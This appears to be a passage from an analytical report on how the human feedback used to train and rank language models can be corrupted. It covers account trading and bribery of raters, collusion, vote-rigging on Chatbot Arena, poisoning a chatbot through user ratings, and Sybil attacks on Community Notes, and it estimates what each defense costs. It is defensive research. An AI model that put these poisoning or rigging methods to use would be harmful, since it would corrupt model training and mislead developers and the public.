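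The customers had reason to worry about confidentiality even apart from Meta. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, drawing on another Business Insider investigation, reports that Scale ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI out of public Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages of instructions, training data and project materials, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google. Some of the files could also be edited. If any of those held raters' instructions, an outsider with no account could have changed the labels of everyone who followed them without knowing any of the raters, even if the raters were kept separate from one another.

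As far as anyone has reported, Google feared that Meta would learn too much, not that it would alter labels. Tampering by the vendor itself is a different problem, but both risks depend on who owns the vendor, and that can change quickly. After the sale in June 2025, a developer that had carefully chosen an independent vendor a month earlier was relying on a competitor's affiliate.

Leaving Scale didn't make the industry much less concentrated. Buteau names Mercor, Handshake AI, Turing and Surge AI among the companies competing for the work, and The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake and Mercor have grown fast. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are all Mercor clients, so laboratories that were uneasy about sharing a vendor Meta had invested in now share another. A vendor that serves three leading laboratories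 is a more valuable target for an attacker than a vendor that serves one.

### Fraud for pay and the opening it leaves

The evidence in these cases shows people cheating for money. Felix wanted accounts to use or sell, the spammers wanted to be paid for gibberish, and Mugo wanted work for the team. None of the investigations found anyone trying to change a model's output. AlgorithmWatch did suspect criminal networks, partly because someone in the WhatsApp group invited its fake Spanish persona to join a credit card fraud, but the aim of that fraud was also money.

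The evidence can't rule out planned manipulation either, because nobody was looking for it. The reporters examined advertisements, chats and internal memos, but did not analyze any labels. They found the fraud because it was crude or because the people involved advertised. A group that wanted influence would have reason to do good work and avoid attention.

The fraud does show that many people whom the vendor had not vetted got into paid projects under other people's names, and that some stayed for months. Someone with a political or commercial aim could have got in the same way. Most attacks on computer systems cost the attacker money, but here the attacker's wages could have covered most of the expense.

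An organizer who obtains accounts must still get them onto the target project, and the vendor decides who works on which project. The Kenyan with the Canadian account complained that it had received no tasks that week. If an organizer holds 40 of Outlier's 900,000 accounts and a project draws 400 raters at random, the chance that it draws any of the 40 is below 2%. But developers increasingly pay for specialists, and specialist pools are small. If the same project needs physicists and draws its 400 from 2,000 qualified accounts, including all 40 of the organizer's, it will draw about eight of them. With an equal split of the work, those eight would do 2% of it. Mugo's team offered mathematics, physics and chemistry. The move from general raters to experts thus makes false credentials more valuable to an attacker, and Inc.'s sources say that Scale had failed to check credentials.

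An attacker could also bribe the people who legitimately hold the accounts. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) cites a Time investigation which found that Sama's Kenyan employees earned less than two dollars an hour for the work on ChatGPT. At that wage, doubling someone's income for a year costs about $4,000, compared with $800,000 for a lawyer who earns $400 an hour. SOMO, a Dutch center that researches multinational companies, also mentions workers in the Philippines who labeled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale and reported earning less than the legal minimum. A developer who saves on wages also makes raters cheaper to bribe, even though poorly paid people are no more dishonest than others.

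Raters may also have motives other than money. In a survey of US data workers published by the union CWA, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Almost half worried about the use of AI to suppress free speech. The survey measured beliefs, and most people who feel resentment never resort to sabotage. Still, the findings suggest that a person looking for sympathetic colleagues would find some, depending on who knows whom.

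### What it costs to know who is rating

An identity check at sign-up shows who opened an account, but if accounts can change hands, it shows little about who uses the account a month later. To find out, vendors have to repeat the check and monitor people while they work. Scale AI does both, and has had problems with European privacy law as a result.

On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale over Outlier, each on behalf of an individual worker. Two were filed in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale has no main office in the European Union, so the cases go to four national regulators instead of a single lead authority, as Rijo explains. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, noyb accuses Outlier of putting advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, requiring repeated biometric checks by the verification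 company Persona, and failing to answer workers' requests for their own data. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the Dutch complaint includes a recording of one worker's network traffic on May 22, 2026, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. The French complaint alleges that one of these trackers logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Reuters counted as many as 19 trackers in the filings it reviewed.

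Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately.

Popular AI (2026) reviewed Outlier's policies in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. The policies confirm that the monitoring is extensive, though they don't settle whether it is lawful. The privacy policy of March 2026 allows Scale to collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and to keep verification data for up to two years after a person's last contact with the company. A notice of August 2026 covers projects that use a screen-monitoring tool, which takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include other tabs and private messages. Scale says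 it deletes ordinary captures after seven days and video after 90, with exceptions. An automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

The same notice complicates Scale's public defense. According to the notice, Scale's legal ground for screen monitoring under the GDPR is the company's "legitimate interests", not consent. This ground requires weighing those interests against the worker's rights. Workers may refuse the tool, but they then lose access to paid sessions on the projects that require it. They can still work on other projects.

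These measures vary widely in how much they protect independence. Repeated face checks directly address account trading, since they test whether the person at the keyboard is the one who signed up. Screenshots could catch raters who let a chatbot choose for them, but whether they catch many is unknown because Scale has published no results. Advertising trackers tell TikTok or LinkedIn that someone has opened a page on Outlier, which does nothing to establish who that person is, and Outlier's privacy policy describes sharing data with advertising networks as marketing. If the regulators banned the trackers and allowed the face checks, the developers who buy Outlier's labels would lose no protection.

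Collecting the data also creates a security risk. An attacker could use a file with the names, faces, addresses and project histories of hundreds of thousands of raters to choose whom to bribe or threaten. One vendor once kept its clients' confidential manuals in public documents, and it would need much better security for this file. The obvious way to find people with accounts at several vendors is to compare the vendors' worker lists, but that would put even more of this information in one place.

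To protect a panel, a developer may only need to know that each rater is a different person and that nobody else controls their account. It doesn't need their browsing habits or, for many projects, their exact location. A vendor could check for duplicate faces and shared payment details among the raters on one project, report only the number of matches to the developer, and then delete the comparison. This check would still miss friends, relatives and former colleagues who have their own accounts, collect their own pay, and talk to each other about the work.

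## Do raters know and influence one another?

Raters with separate accounts and pay may still be friends who discuss their work, and a platform's records rarely show it. Amazon's Mechanical Turk gives its workers no way to contact one another, so the people who hire them have often assumed they are strangers. Two 2016 studies by overlapping teams at Microsoft Research found that many of the workers knew one another.

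### A map of the crowd

Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to map their own contacts. Each worker invented a nickname and swapped it with any other workers they knew, however they liked. To record a tie, a worker had to type in the other person's nickname. Almost every tie on the map therefore connects two people who had communicated.

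In August and September 2015, 10,354 workers completed the task. This was close to a census of active workers, since an earlier estimate had put the pool shared by seven university laboratories at about 11,800 people. Of the 10,354, 1,389 (13.4%) had a tie to at least one other worker, and 994 of them formed a single group in which a chain of acquaintances linked any two members. The next-largest group had 49 members. Half of the connected workers had at most two ties, but one had 321.

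Workers mostly knew people in their own country. Only 11% of the ties among American and Indian workers linked the two countries, compared with about 25% if nationality had made no difference. Age, gender and education had no clear effect. This is some of the best evidence that recruiting in several countries makes raters less likely to know each other, though it doesn't separate raters within a country.

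The figure of 13.4% is probably too low. A worker had to interrupt paid work to contact friends, and those friends had to take the task as well. Yin and colleagues paid nothing extra for reporting a tie, so that nobody would invent any. Workers who were breaking the rules together also had a reason not to report their ties. The task may have inflated the figure by prompting some strangers to talk for the first time, but this error is probably smaller.

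People can also influence each other without knowing each other's nicknames. In the same survey, 59% of workers said they regularly used at least one online forum for Mechanical Turk workers. About 90% of the recorded ties were through forums. Nearly a third of the connected workers used more than one forum, so news could easily pass from one forum to another.

### What workers tell each other

In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Ali and colleagues combined 118 interviews in India with surveys on four platforms to find out what workers share. One platform was Microsoft's UHRS, where the work included evaluating search queries, a forerunner of today's preference rating.

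Much of the sharing was about finding and keeping work. Friends helped each other open accounts and avoid scams. One man in Hyderabad belonged to a group of about 150 Facebook friends who alerted each other to good tasks, sometimes by phoning and hanging up before the call connected, to save money.

Others shared the work itself. A married couple on UHRS passed tasks back and forth, with the wife taking the language tasks and the husband the visual ones. A mother asked her sons to help her classify adult content. When instructions were unclear, about 10% of workers across the platforms typically asked a forum or a friend who did the same kind of work. One account may therefore combine the judgments of several people in a household, and a worker may follow a friend's reading of the instructions instead of the developer's.

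Even a harmless tip about a good task changes who does the rating. Gray and colleagues posted a one-minute task that asked workers to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Of the 4,856 responses, 41% came through forums and 36% through searching the site. On days when more than 100 people took the task, the forums' share was 55%. In *How do Crowdworker Communities and Microtask Markets Influence Each Other?*, Yang, van der Valk and colleagues analyzed 3.1 million forum messages and found that workers completed a task 59% faster, on average, in the first hour after someone mentioned it on a forum.

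A project that accepts whoever comes first tends to fill up with acquaintances. Among connected workers on one forum, MTurkGrind, two people who took Yin and colleagues' task on the same day had a 7.7% chance of a tie, compared with 1.0% for two people who took it on different days. Some of this gap may be because people who were online together could swap nicknames more easily.

### Raters on Google's AI

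Preference raters have had even easier ways to talk to one another than Mechanical Turk workers had in 2015. InstructGPT's contractors shared a chat room with the researchers, and Mercor put several hundred people in one Slack channel. The fullest account of contact among current raters is about GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose US employees grade and rewrite answers for Google's AI products.

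GlobalLogic had long encouraged its remote employees to socialize online, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). In January 2025, members of the Alphabet Workers Union used the company's social channels to send a survey about pay and working conditions to all 1,800 or so of their coworkers. Fraizer reports that two weeks later, the company banned use of the channels during working hours. The union's complaint to the federal labor board describes a narrower rule, which prohibited discussion of wages but allowed other topics unrelated to work, according to *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025). In a recording the union shared, a manager urges employees to "share memes" but to keep talk of money and benefits private.

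The company then fired Ricardo Levario, a team leader who had circulated the survey. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said that Hitachi was responsible for its own employees' working conditions.

The raters seem to have stayed in contact despite the restrictions. Union membership tripled after the firing, and members talked in a private chat until a manager got into it. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that the raters had already formed private groups in late 2023, and that GlobalLogic ordered employees back to the office in July 2024. So the company was limiting online conversation among people it had told to work in the same building.

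If the rule had been meant to protect the labels, it would have been the wrong way round. Discussing wages does no harm to a reward model, but joking about a chatbot's answers might, if one rater persuades another that a certain kind of answer is ridiculous.

### Drifting toward a common view

Honest raters who talk can come to share opinions they would not have formed separately. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues ran the classic experiment on this, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times, and earned money for coming close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates, depending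 on the question.

When students could see others' estimates, their own estimates converged. The group's collective estimate barely improved, but the students became more confident. The true value also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who took the narrow range as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

Later work is more favorable to social influence. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that it reliably improved a group's estimates in decentralized networks, where nobody has outsized influence. One reason is that people who are close to the truth tend to revise their answers less, and so pull the others toward it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with a total of 2,885 people and found that the shape of the network was not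 enough to predict the result, because the effect of centralization depended on how the group's first estimates were distributed. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) concludes that discussion usually makes people more accurate, but can make them less accurate when some have disproportionate influence.

However, these findings are about numerical estimates, and a preference label is a choice between two options. Twelve people can all move their estimates toward an average of 170 murders, but if 60% of raters choose answer A, each rater must still choose either A or B. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) tested questions with two options in *The Crowd Classification Problem*. In each of 60 trials, 20 people answered a question such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve their lives. They then saw how the others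 had voted and could change their answers.

People in the majority had little reason to switch, so the majority usually grew, whether it was right or wrong. In the 33 groups that started with a correct majority, the share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points. In the 26 that started with a wrong majority, it fell by an average of 6.3 points. One group was evenly split. People who were wrong changed their answers more often than people who were right (21% against 13%), but not often enough to correct the groups that started out wrong.

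Across all the groups, the share of correct votes rose slightly because more groups had started out right than wrong. The danger is in comparisons that mislead most raters. In one group, a wrong majority grew from 53% to 74%. A majority vote would have given the same wrong label either way, but a reward model trained on the individual votes would learn a much larger error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer's advantage would grow from log(53/47), or 0.12, to log(74/26), or 1.05. A developer who used agreement to decide which labels to trust would also be more likely to keep the wrong label.

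Asking raters to exchange scores instead of votes may not help. Becker and colleagues give the example of a committee deciding whether to buy software for $100,000 or build it. Building would cost less, but the members don't know that. After they share their estimates, the average estimate of the cost of building drops from $132,500 to $120,000, which is closer to the truth. But the share who vote against building rises from 60% to 80%, because two members who had correctly put the cost below $100,000 moved toward the average and now put it above $100,000.

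An influential person can turn a minority into a majority. Suppose 14 of 20 raters in a chat group prefer answer A and six prefer B. In Becker and colleagues' model, the group will tend toward A if everyone's opinion counts equally, but toward B if the opinion of one of the six counts for more than those of nine ordinary members combined. A team leader or a popular forum moderator could plausibly have that much influence. An attacker in such a position could steer honest raters by giving advice, without asking anyone to lie or controlling a second account.

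Nobody appears to have run these experiments on preference labels. The participants were strangers who saw exact vote counts, which raters rarely see when they talk about their work. But the participants also answered factual questions for money, and raters judging tone or helpfulness have less reason to keep their first opinion.

### Copied answers and how to catch them

Collusion differs from drift because the raters agree to coordinate. In the cases researchers describe, they mostly want to save effort or earn more, not steer a model. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, studied participants who copied one another's ratings and changed a few to disguise it. Their program detected these groups fairly accurately in both simulated and real data, without examples of known colluders. Removing the effect of the copying brought average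 ratings closer to their true values.

Unusually high agreement between two raters can be a sign of copying. If one rater with a 30% error rate copies another and reverses one answer in ten, the two agree on 90% of comparisons instead of the 58% expected from independent raters with that error rate. This difference would be easy to detect in a hundred shared comparisons. High agreement doesn't prove copying, because two excellent raters who are each wrong only 5% of the time also agree on about 90%. Gold questions can distinguish the two cases. The excellent raters would give the same wrong answer on only one question in 400, while the copier and the original would do so on more than one in four.

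Other methods use the same kind of evidence. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021) note in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* that most programs that infer correct labels from several workers' answers assume the workers are independent. Their method examines workers in pairs and estimates collusion, each worker's ability and the correct labels together. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a method that estimates the chance of collusion from workers' past behavior on shared tasks, then recommends teams whose members are unlikely to collude.

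All of this requires raters to judge some of the same comparisons, which doesn't happen if the developer buys only one label per comparison. It also works best against colluders who copy everything, not those who coordinate only on one company's product. It can't distinguish friends who copy each other from strangers who consult the same chatbot.

### What isolation would cost

A developer could try to stop raters from talking to each other at all, but contact also improves their work. The man in Hyderabad had more of his work rejected when he was new, and relied on a childhood neighbor to explain unfamiliar tasks and recommend fair employers. An isolated rater who misreads an instruction may never find out. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic forbade content moderators to ask each other too many questions while expecting them to be 97% accurate. Such a rule probably leaves more individual mistakes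 in the ratings, even though it removes one source of shared mistakes.

Contact between raters also protects them. GlobalLogic's raters used it to compare wages, and Fraizer found that those hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. Some raters had to read and view violent and abusive material. One rater, Faith Frontera, said that the social channels had made the staff feel "less robotic and more human", according to HR Grapevine (2025). A developer that cuts raters off from this support may lose experienced people. It also has some interest in raters being able to bargain for better wages, because the cost of bribing them depends partly on what they earn.

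The most important argument for letting raters talk, as far as capture is concerned, is that they can expose manipulation from above. Suppose a vendor quietly rejects labels that go against one company's product. A rater who loses pay for one such label in a month will probably blame bad luck. A hundred raters who compare their rejections would see that they all involve the same product. Complete isolation would protect raters from one another's influence but leave them defenseless against the vendor, which is the more powerful attacker.

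There is some evidence that this can work. The journalist in Brazil who investigated Meta's outsourced moderators learned through the workers' online groups that they were using ChatGPT. GlobalLogic's union members reached 1,800 people with one survey. Neither case involved an order to falsify labels, so whether raters would notice and report one remains unproven.

### Separating judgments instead of people

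The harm comes from raters coordinating on a particular comparison, so developers can prevent much of it without restricting conversation. The easiest measure is to assign comparisons at random instead of letting raters choose. Yin and colleagues' map has 5,268 ties among about 54 million possible pairs of workers, or about one in 10,000. A panel of nine contains 36 pairs, so about one in 280 randomly drawn panels would include two workers with a recorded tie. If the true number of ties were ten times higher, about one panel in 28 would include two connected workers.

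Random assignment also limits deliberate collusion. Suppose a group does 5% of the work on a project that has three raters judge each comparison. If its members can pick their tasks, they can place two people on each comparison they target and decide 7.5% of all labels. Random assignment by the developer would give them a majority on only 0.7%. Raters lose little except the freedom to pick the tasks they like best or find quickest.

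Hiding who else judges a comparison, and how they voted, burdens raters even less. Developers can also shuffle the order and ID numbers of tasks separately for each rater. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) gives the example of workers who agree to report one label for even-numbered tasks and the opposite label for odd-numbered ones. Shuffling the numbers would defeat this scheme, but it can't stop raters who agree on a rule based on content, such as favoring any answer that praises a certain company.

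Gray and colleagues suggest offering two streams of work, one open to collaboration and one that requires independent answers. They put training data for machine learning in the independent stream. The same rater could then discuss instructions and practice examples with colleagues but judge the real comparisons alone. If a project wants raters to discuss the real comparisons too, it can record each rater's first choice beforehand and keep it alongside the final one. A developer needs the first choices to measure how correlated the raters' errors are.

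These measures work less well in a small pool of specialists. If 20 physicists share one chat channel, every panel drawn from them will consist of acquaintances, and what they agree on after one batch will influence how they label the next. The developer could hire a few more physicists, keep them out of the channel, and give them some of the same comparisons. If the two groups' labels gradually diverge, the developer will know that something in the channel is changing people's judgments, and can read the conversation or ask the members to find the cause.

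## What happens when anyone can be a rater?

Vendors try to establish who their raters are, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button, a public leaderboard and a social network's fact-checking program accept judgments from anyone who opens an account. An attacker who wants more votes in such a system can open more accounts instead of bribing or recruiting raters.

### Counting accounts instead of people

The classic analysis of this problem is Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave Sybil accounts their name. It is about peer-to-peer networks, which work without a central server. Several machines in these networks often do the same task so that one hostile machine can't corrupt the result. Douceur argued that this protection fails if one participant can pose as several.

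Douceur considered three ways to find out whether two identities belong to different participants. A trusted authority can certify them, the system can test them itself, or existing members can vouch for them. Without a trusted authority, an attacker can get around both testing and vouching.

A useful test has to demand something that one participant couldn't do twice in the time allowed, such as solving a hard puzzle. Even then, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest participant the system admits can pass as ten participants. The tests also have to happen at the same time, or an attacker can use the same resources to pass them one after another. For example, if a rating project asked every new account for an hour of screening work, someone with 40 spare hours could open 40 accounts. Vouching has a similar weakness, because if a system admits anyone whom five members recommend,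 five colluding members can admit as many fake members as they like.

A system therefore tolerates fewer dishonest people than dishonest accounts. If it can withstand 5% false accounts and each attacker runs ten, it can withstand only about 0.5% dishonest people. Douceur concluded that large systems need an authority, though it may be implicit. For instance, a website that requires a phone number relies on phone companies to make extra numbers expensive. This makes each additional vote cost money, but it doesn't prove that every account belongs to a different person.

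### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees two answers from randomly chosen models, and votes for the better one before learning which models wrote them. The site then scores each model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which also underlies most reward models.

People can still vote for a favorite model when the models' names are hidden, if they can recognize its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that a simple program could recognize a target model's answers from the words they contained, with more than 95% accuracy on the best prompts. They then used historical votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model appears.

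| Simulated change in rank | Votes the model already had | Added votes | Prompts the attacker submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B, from 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), from 3rd down to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |

Huang and colleagues simulated moving models one place near the top and bottom of the leaderboard, and 14 of the 16 moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. Llama-13B, the lowest-ranked model they studied, rose four places with 381 votes. Dilution does help here. Models with more honest votes were usually harder to move, because each honest vote on a model is evidence about the same score the attacker wants to change.

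*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can raise a target model's ranking without waiting for it to appear. Waiting is most of the work of voting only for the target, and in Llama-13B's case it took about 63 prompts per vote. The attacker can use other comparisons because all the Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two models also affects the rest. If model C has often beaten model A, extra wins for A over other models also raise C's score. Adding a few hundred votes to a record of about 1.7 million was enough to change rankings. With 20,000 added votes, voting strategically in every comparison raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target's appearances.

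Both teams tested defenses. Suspending users who kept giving the same response removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. Statistical tests caught attackers whose votes differed from normal preferences, but mostly missed those who copied the public ranking when they had no reason to cheat. Huang and colleagues found that publishing a slightly altered ranking could expose these attackers too, but made the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a strong favorite, but the strategic attacks still gained six places or more. Such a filter would also discard honest votes for an underrated model, making existing rankings harder to correct.

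Raising the cost of each action is more promising. Without any defenses, the attack that Huang and colleagues simulated would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognizes the target. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare a new one each time, at about $2.20. Moving Llama-13B up four places would then cost about $53,000.

The teams warned the site's operator in August and September 2024. The operator told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. It already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. By January 2025 it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated programs). The studies simulated the effect of votes that got past such defenses, so they are a poor guide to how exposed the site is in 2026.

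The vote counts from Chatbot Arena can't be converted into poisoning rates, because a leaderboard works differently from a reward model. A leaderboard gives each language model a single score, and changing that score doesn't alter anything the model writes. It is also easier to disturb, since neighboring models can have nearly equal scores and a tiny shift is enough to swap them. A reward model scores individual answers to many kinds of prompts, and an attacker has to change those scores enough to affect a language model's training.

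Some of the leaderboard findings also apply to reward model training. False labels on one set of comparisons can change the scores of answers outside that set, and removing the model's name from an answer does little to stop a rater from favoring a company whose models have a recognizable style.

### A chatbot that learns from its users

Public ratings can also enter training directly. *LLM Hypnosis* tested whether an ordinary user could teach a chatbot something false. The user can write prompts and rate the answers but can't edit the answers, so they have to get the model to produce the false statement some of the time and then reward it with a thumbs-up.

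The experiments simulated these ratings and mixed them with ordinary feedback from a public dataset. Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and KTO, a training method that resembles DPO but learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs. The standard dataset had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

The largest effects required more access than any user has. When the attacker could also write the answers used in the training data, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures are an upper limit on what feedback training can teach the model.

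With an ordinary user's access and the same poisoning rate, the results were weaker. The share of multiple-choice questions on which the model affirmed that a fictional animal existed rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Each question had only two options, so the lower figure is about what guessing would produce. The attack worked better with false financial news, which the model chose 81% of the time, but it had already chosen it 34% of the time before the attack.

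The false facts mostly did not appear in open-ended answers, which are closer to normal use. With datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10 to 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to the answers it had given before training. When half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of its answers contained the false claims. Insecure code was the exception, since a poisoning rate of 10% was enough to make the model skip a standard security check in 60% of its programs. The model could presumably already write code this way, so the ratings only had to make an existing behavior more common.

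The attack was also much weaker under DPO. *LLM Hypnosis* calls the effects comparable to KTO's, but its figures are only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers.

Diluting the poisoned ratings did little to prevent the attack. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Souly and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning. The ordinary ratings hardly contradicted the false news because they came from a general collection of prompts, few of which can have been about that week's stock market.

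A deployed chatbot would probably be less exposed than Zephyr was. A hundred thumbs-up ratings for nearly identical conversations would be easy to find, and a developer could remove duplicates or limit how many ratings it uses from each account. The developer could also combine users' ratings with other rewards, or use them only to measure satisfaction. *LLM Hypnosis* did not test the attack on a commercial system, and it acknowledges that such systems may have their own safeguards.

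However, a limit per account protects the pipeline only if attackers can't easily get many accounts. If a developer uses at most five ratings from each account, an attacker needs 20 accounts to supply 100 ratings. An attacker would also face little contradiction from honest users if the subject were an obscure supplier or a candidate for local office, but would then reach only a small audience.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

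Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking program on the social network X, has an open pool of raters. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, rather than simply counting votes. Meta has adopted the same core algorithm.

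Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a collaboration between Stanford and X's own team, describe how this works. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is the user's generosity. The user's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's position, f_n, lie on a single scale, which in practice mostly reflects politics. The note's helpfulness, i_n, is the support that these terms can't explain. The algorithm estimates all the values together from everyone's ratings. A note is published only if its i_n is at least 0.40, its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

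For a single note, the calculation amounts to fitting a straight line to the ratings, with the raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis. Suppose that raters at +0.5 all find a note helpful and raters at −0.5 all reject it. If we ignore raters' generosity and the penalties that keep the estimates small, the line rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at a viewpoint of 0. Subtracting the general level, about 0.17 in X's data, leaves an i_n of 0.33, which is too low. The slope, f_n, is 1, which is too steep.

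Adding a thousand more supporters at +0.5 changes nothing, because the line still passes through the same two points. A group of Sybil accounts that would easily win a majority vote therefore gains nothing here if they all belong to the same camp. If both sides find the note helpful, the line is flat and i_n is 0.83.

The penalties delay publication further. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that every note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, so even a note that everyone finds helpful needs nine real ratings to reach 0.40. X publishes only about 9% of notes.

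The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, which an attacker can choose. This weakness matters for any defense based on diverse raters. A developer who recruits in several countries has at least some outside evidence that its raters differ, whereas on Community Notes the evidence comes from the accounts' own ratings.

Selvam and colleagues simulated an attacker with 100 accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes to appear to hold a particular viewpoint. The accounts covered most of the scale, from about −0.4 to 0.4. They then calculated how many ratings from such accounts would push a rejected note over the threshold. Of the notes with below-median scores, 7.0% needed fewer than ten, rising to 10.7% if the attacker could also reach the extremes of the scale. Ten accounts would cost about $30 a month, almost all of it for phone numbers.

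These figures describe only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes the same way, checks whether a note's score depends on the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. The attacker's accounts would meet the last requirement by design, but they become easier to detect as matching accounts each time the attacker reuses them.

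### The veto

Blocking a note is much easier than publishing one. Laprevotte added ratings from a few coordinated accounts to a reconstruction of the core algorithm and counted how many notes changed status. The accounts in this table already had a rating history.

| Coordinated accounts | Pending notes they could publish | Published notes they could suppress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 39.9% |
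| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

The reconstruction matches X's decisions only moderately well and leaves out several safeguards, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the imbalance follows from the design, because requiring both sides to agree gives each side something close to a veto. Many published notes are also only just above the threshold.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied suppression on a larger scale. They ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When about 20% of the raters coordinated against helpful notes with one political leaning, the algorithm suppressed all of those notes and treated the others as before. If the honest raters were polarized and mostly rated notes from one side, a coordinated group as small as 5% of raters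 could suppress nearly all the targeted notes.

A filter is supposed to remove raters who disagree too often with the final decisions. It worked while bad raters were rare, but once there were enough of them to change the decisions, their ratings matched the outcome and the filter no longer removed them. Any quality check that compares raters with the consensus could fail in the same way, including a vendor's check on paid raters.

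The simulated raters follow simple rules, and Truong and colleagues could not observe how real raters decide. Their attack cut the share of targeted notes that got published from around 20% to around 1%, a drop that an operator could notice if it knew which group of notes to watch.

Changing the formula can help against some attacks. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving more weight to raters whose past ratings tracked the estimated quality of notes after allowing for politics. When simulated attackers were added to real data from before the 2024 US election, the targeted notes' scores moved substantially less than under X's formula. Colluders who rated honestly until they attacked would presumably keep most of their influence.

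Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong as that of several notes published earlier. Used alongside the existing algorithm, this rule reduces the share of published notes that one established account can suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it also raises the share of pending notes that five accounts can publish from 4.0% to 17.7%. Making notes harder to suppress tends to make it easier for a few accounts to get them published, so an operator has to decide which kind of manipulation it is more concerned about.

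That choice may depend on the country. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, considered in *Community Notes* (2026) whether Meta should expand its program beyond the United States. It warned that coordinated disinformation networks might abuse the notes, and that expansion could pose serious human rights risks under repressive governments and during conflicts and some elections. Phone checks would not stop a government that can order thousands of employees to open real accounts instead of creating Sybils.

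### Who chooses what to rate

The most useful defense X has added is to ask contributors to rate particular notes. An attacker who can choose which notes to rate can concentrate every account on a single target. Contributors can still rate any note they like, but X now also calculates each note's score from only the ratings it requested, and blocks the note if that score differs too much from the score based on all ratings. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost of a $30 attack to about $3,000.

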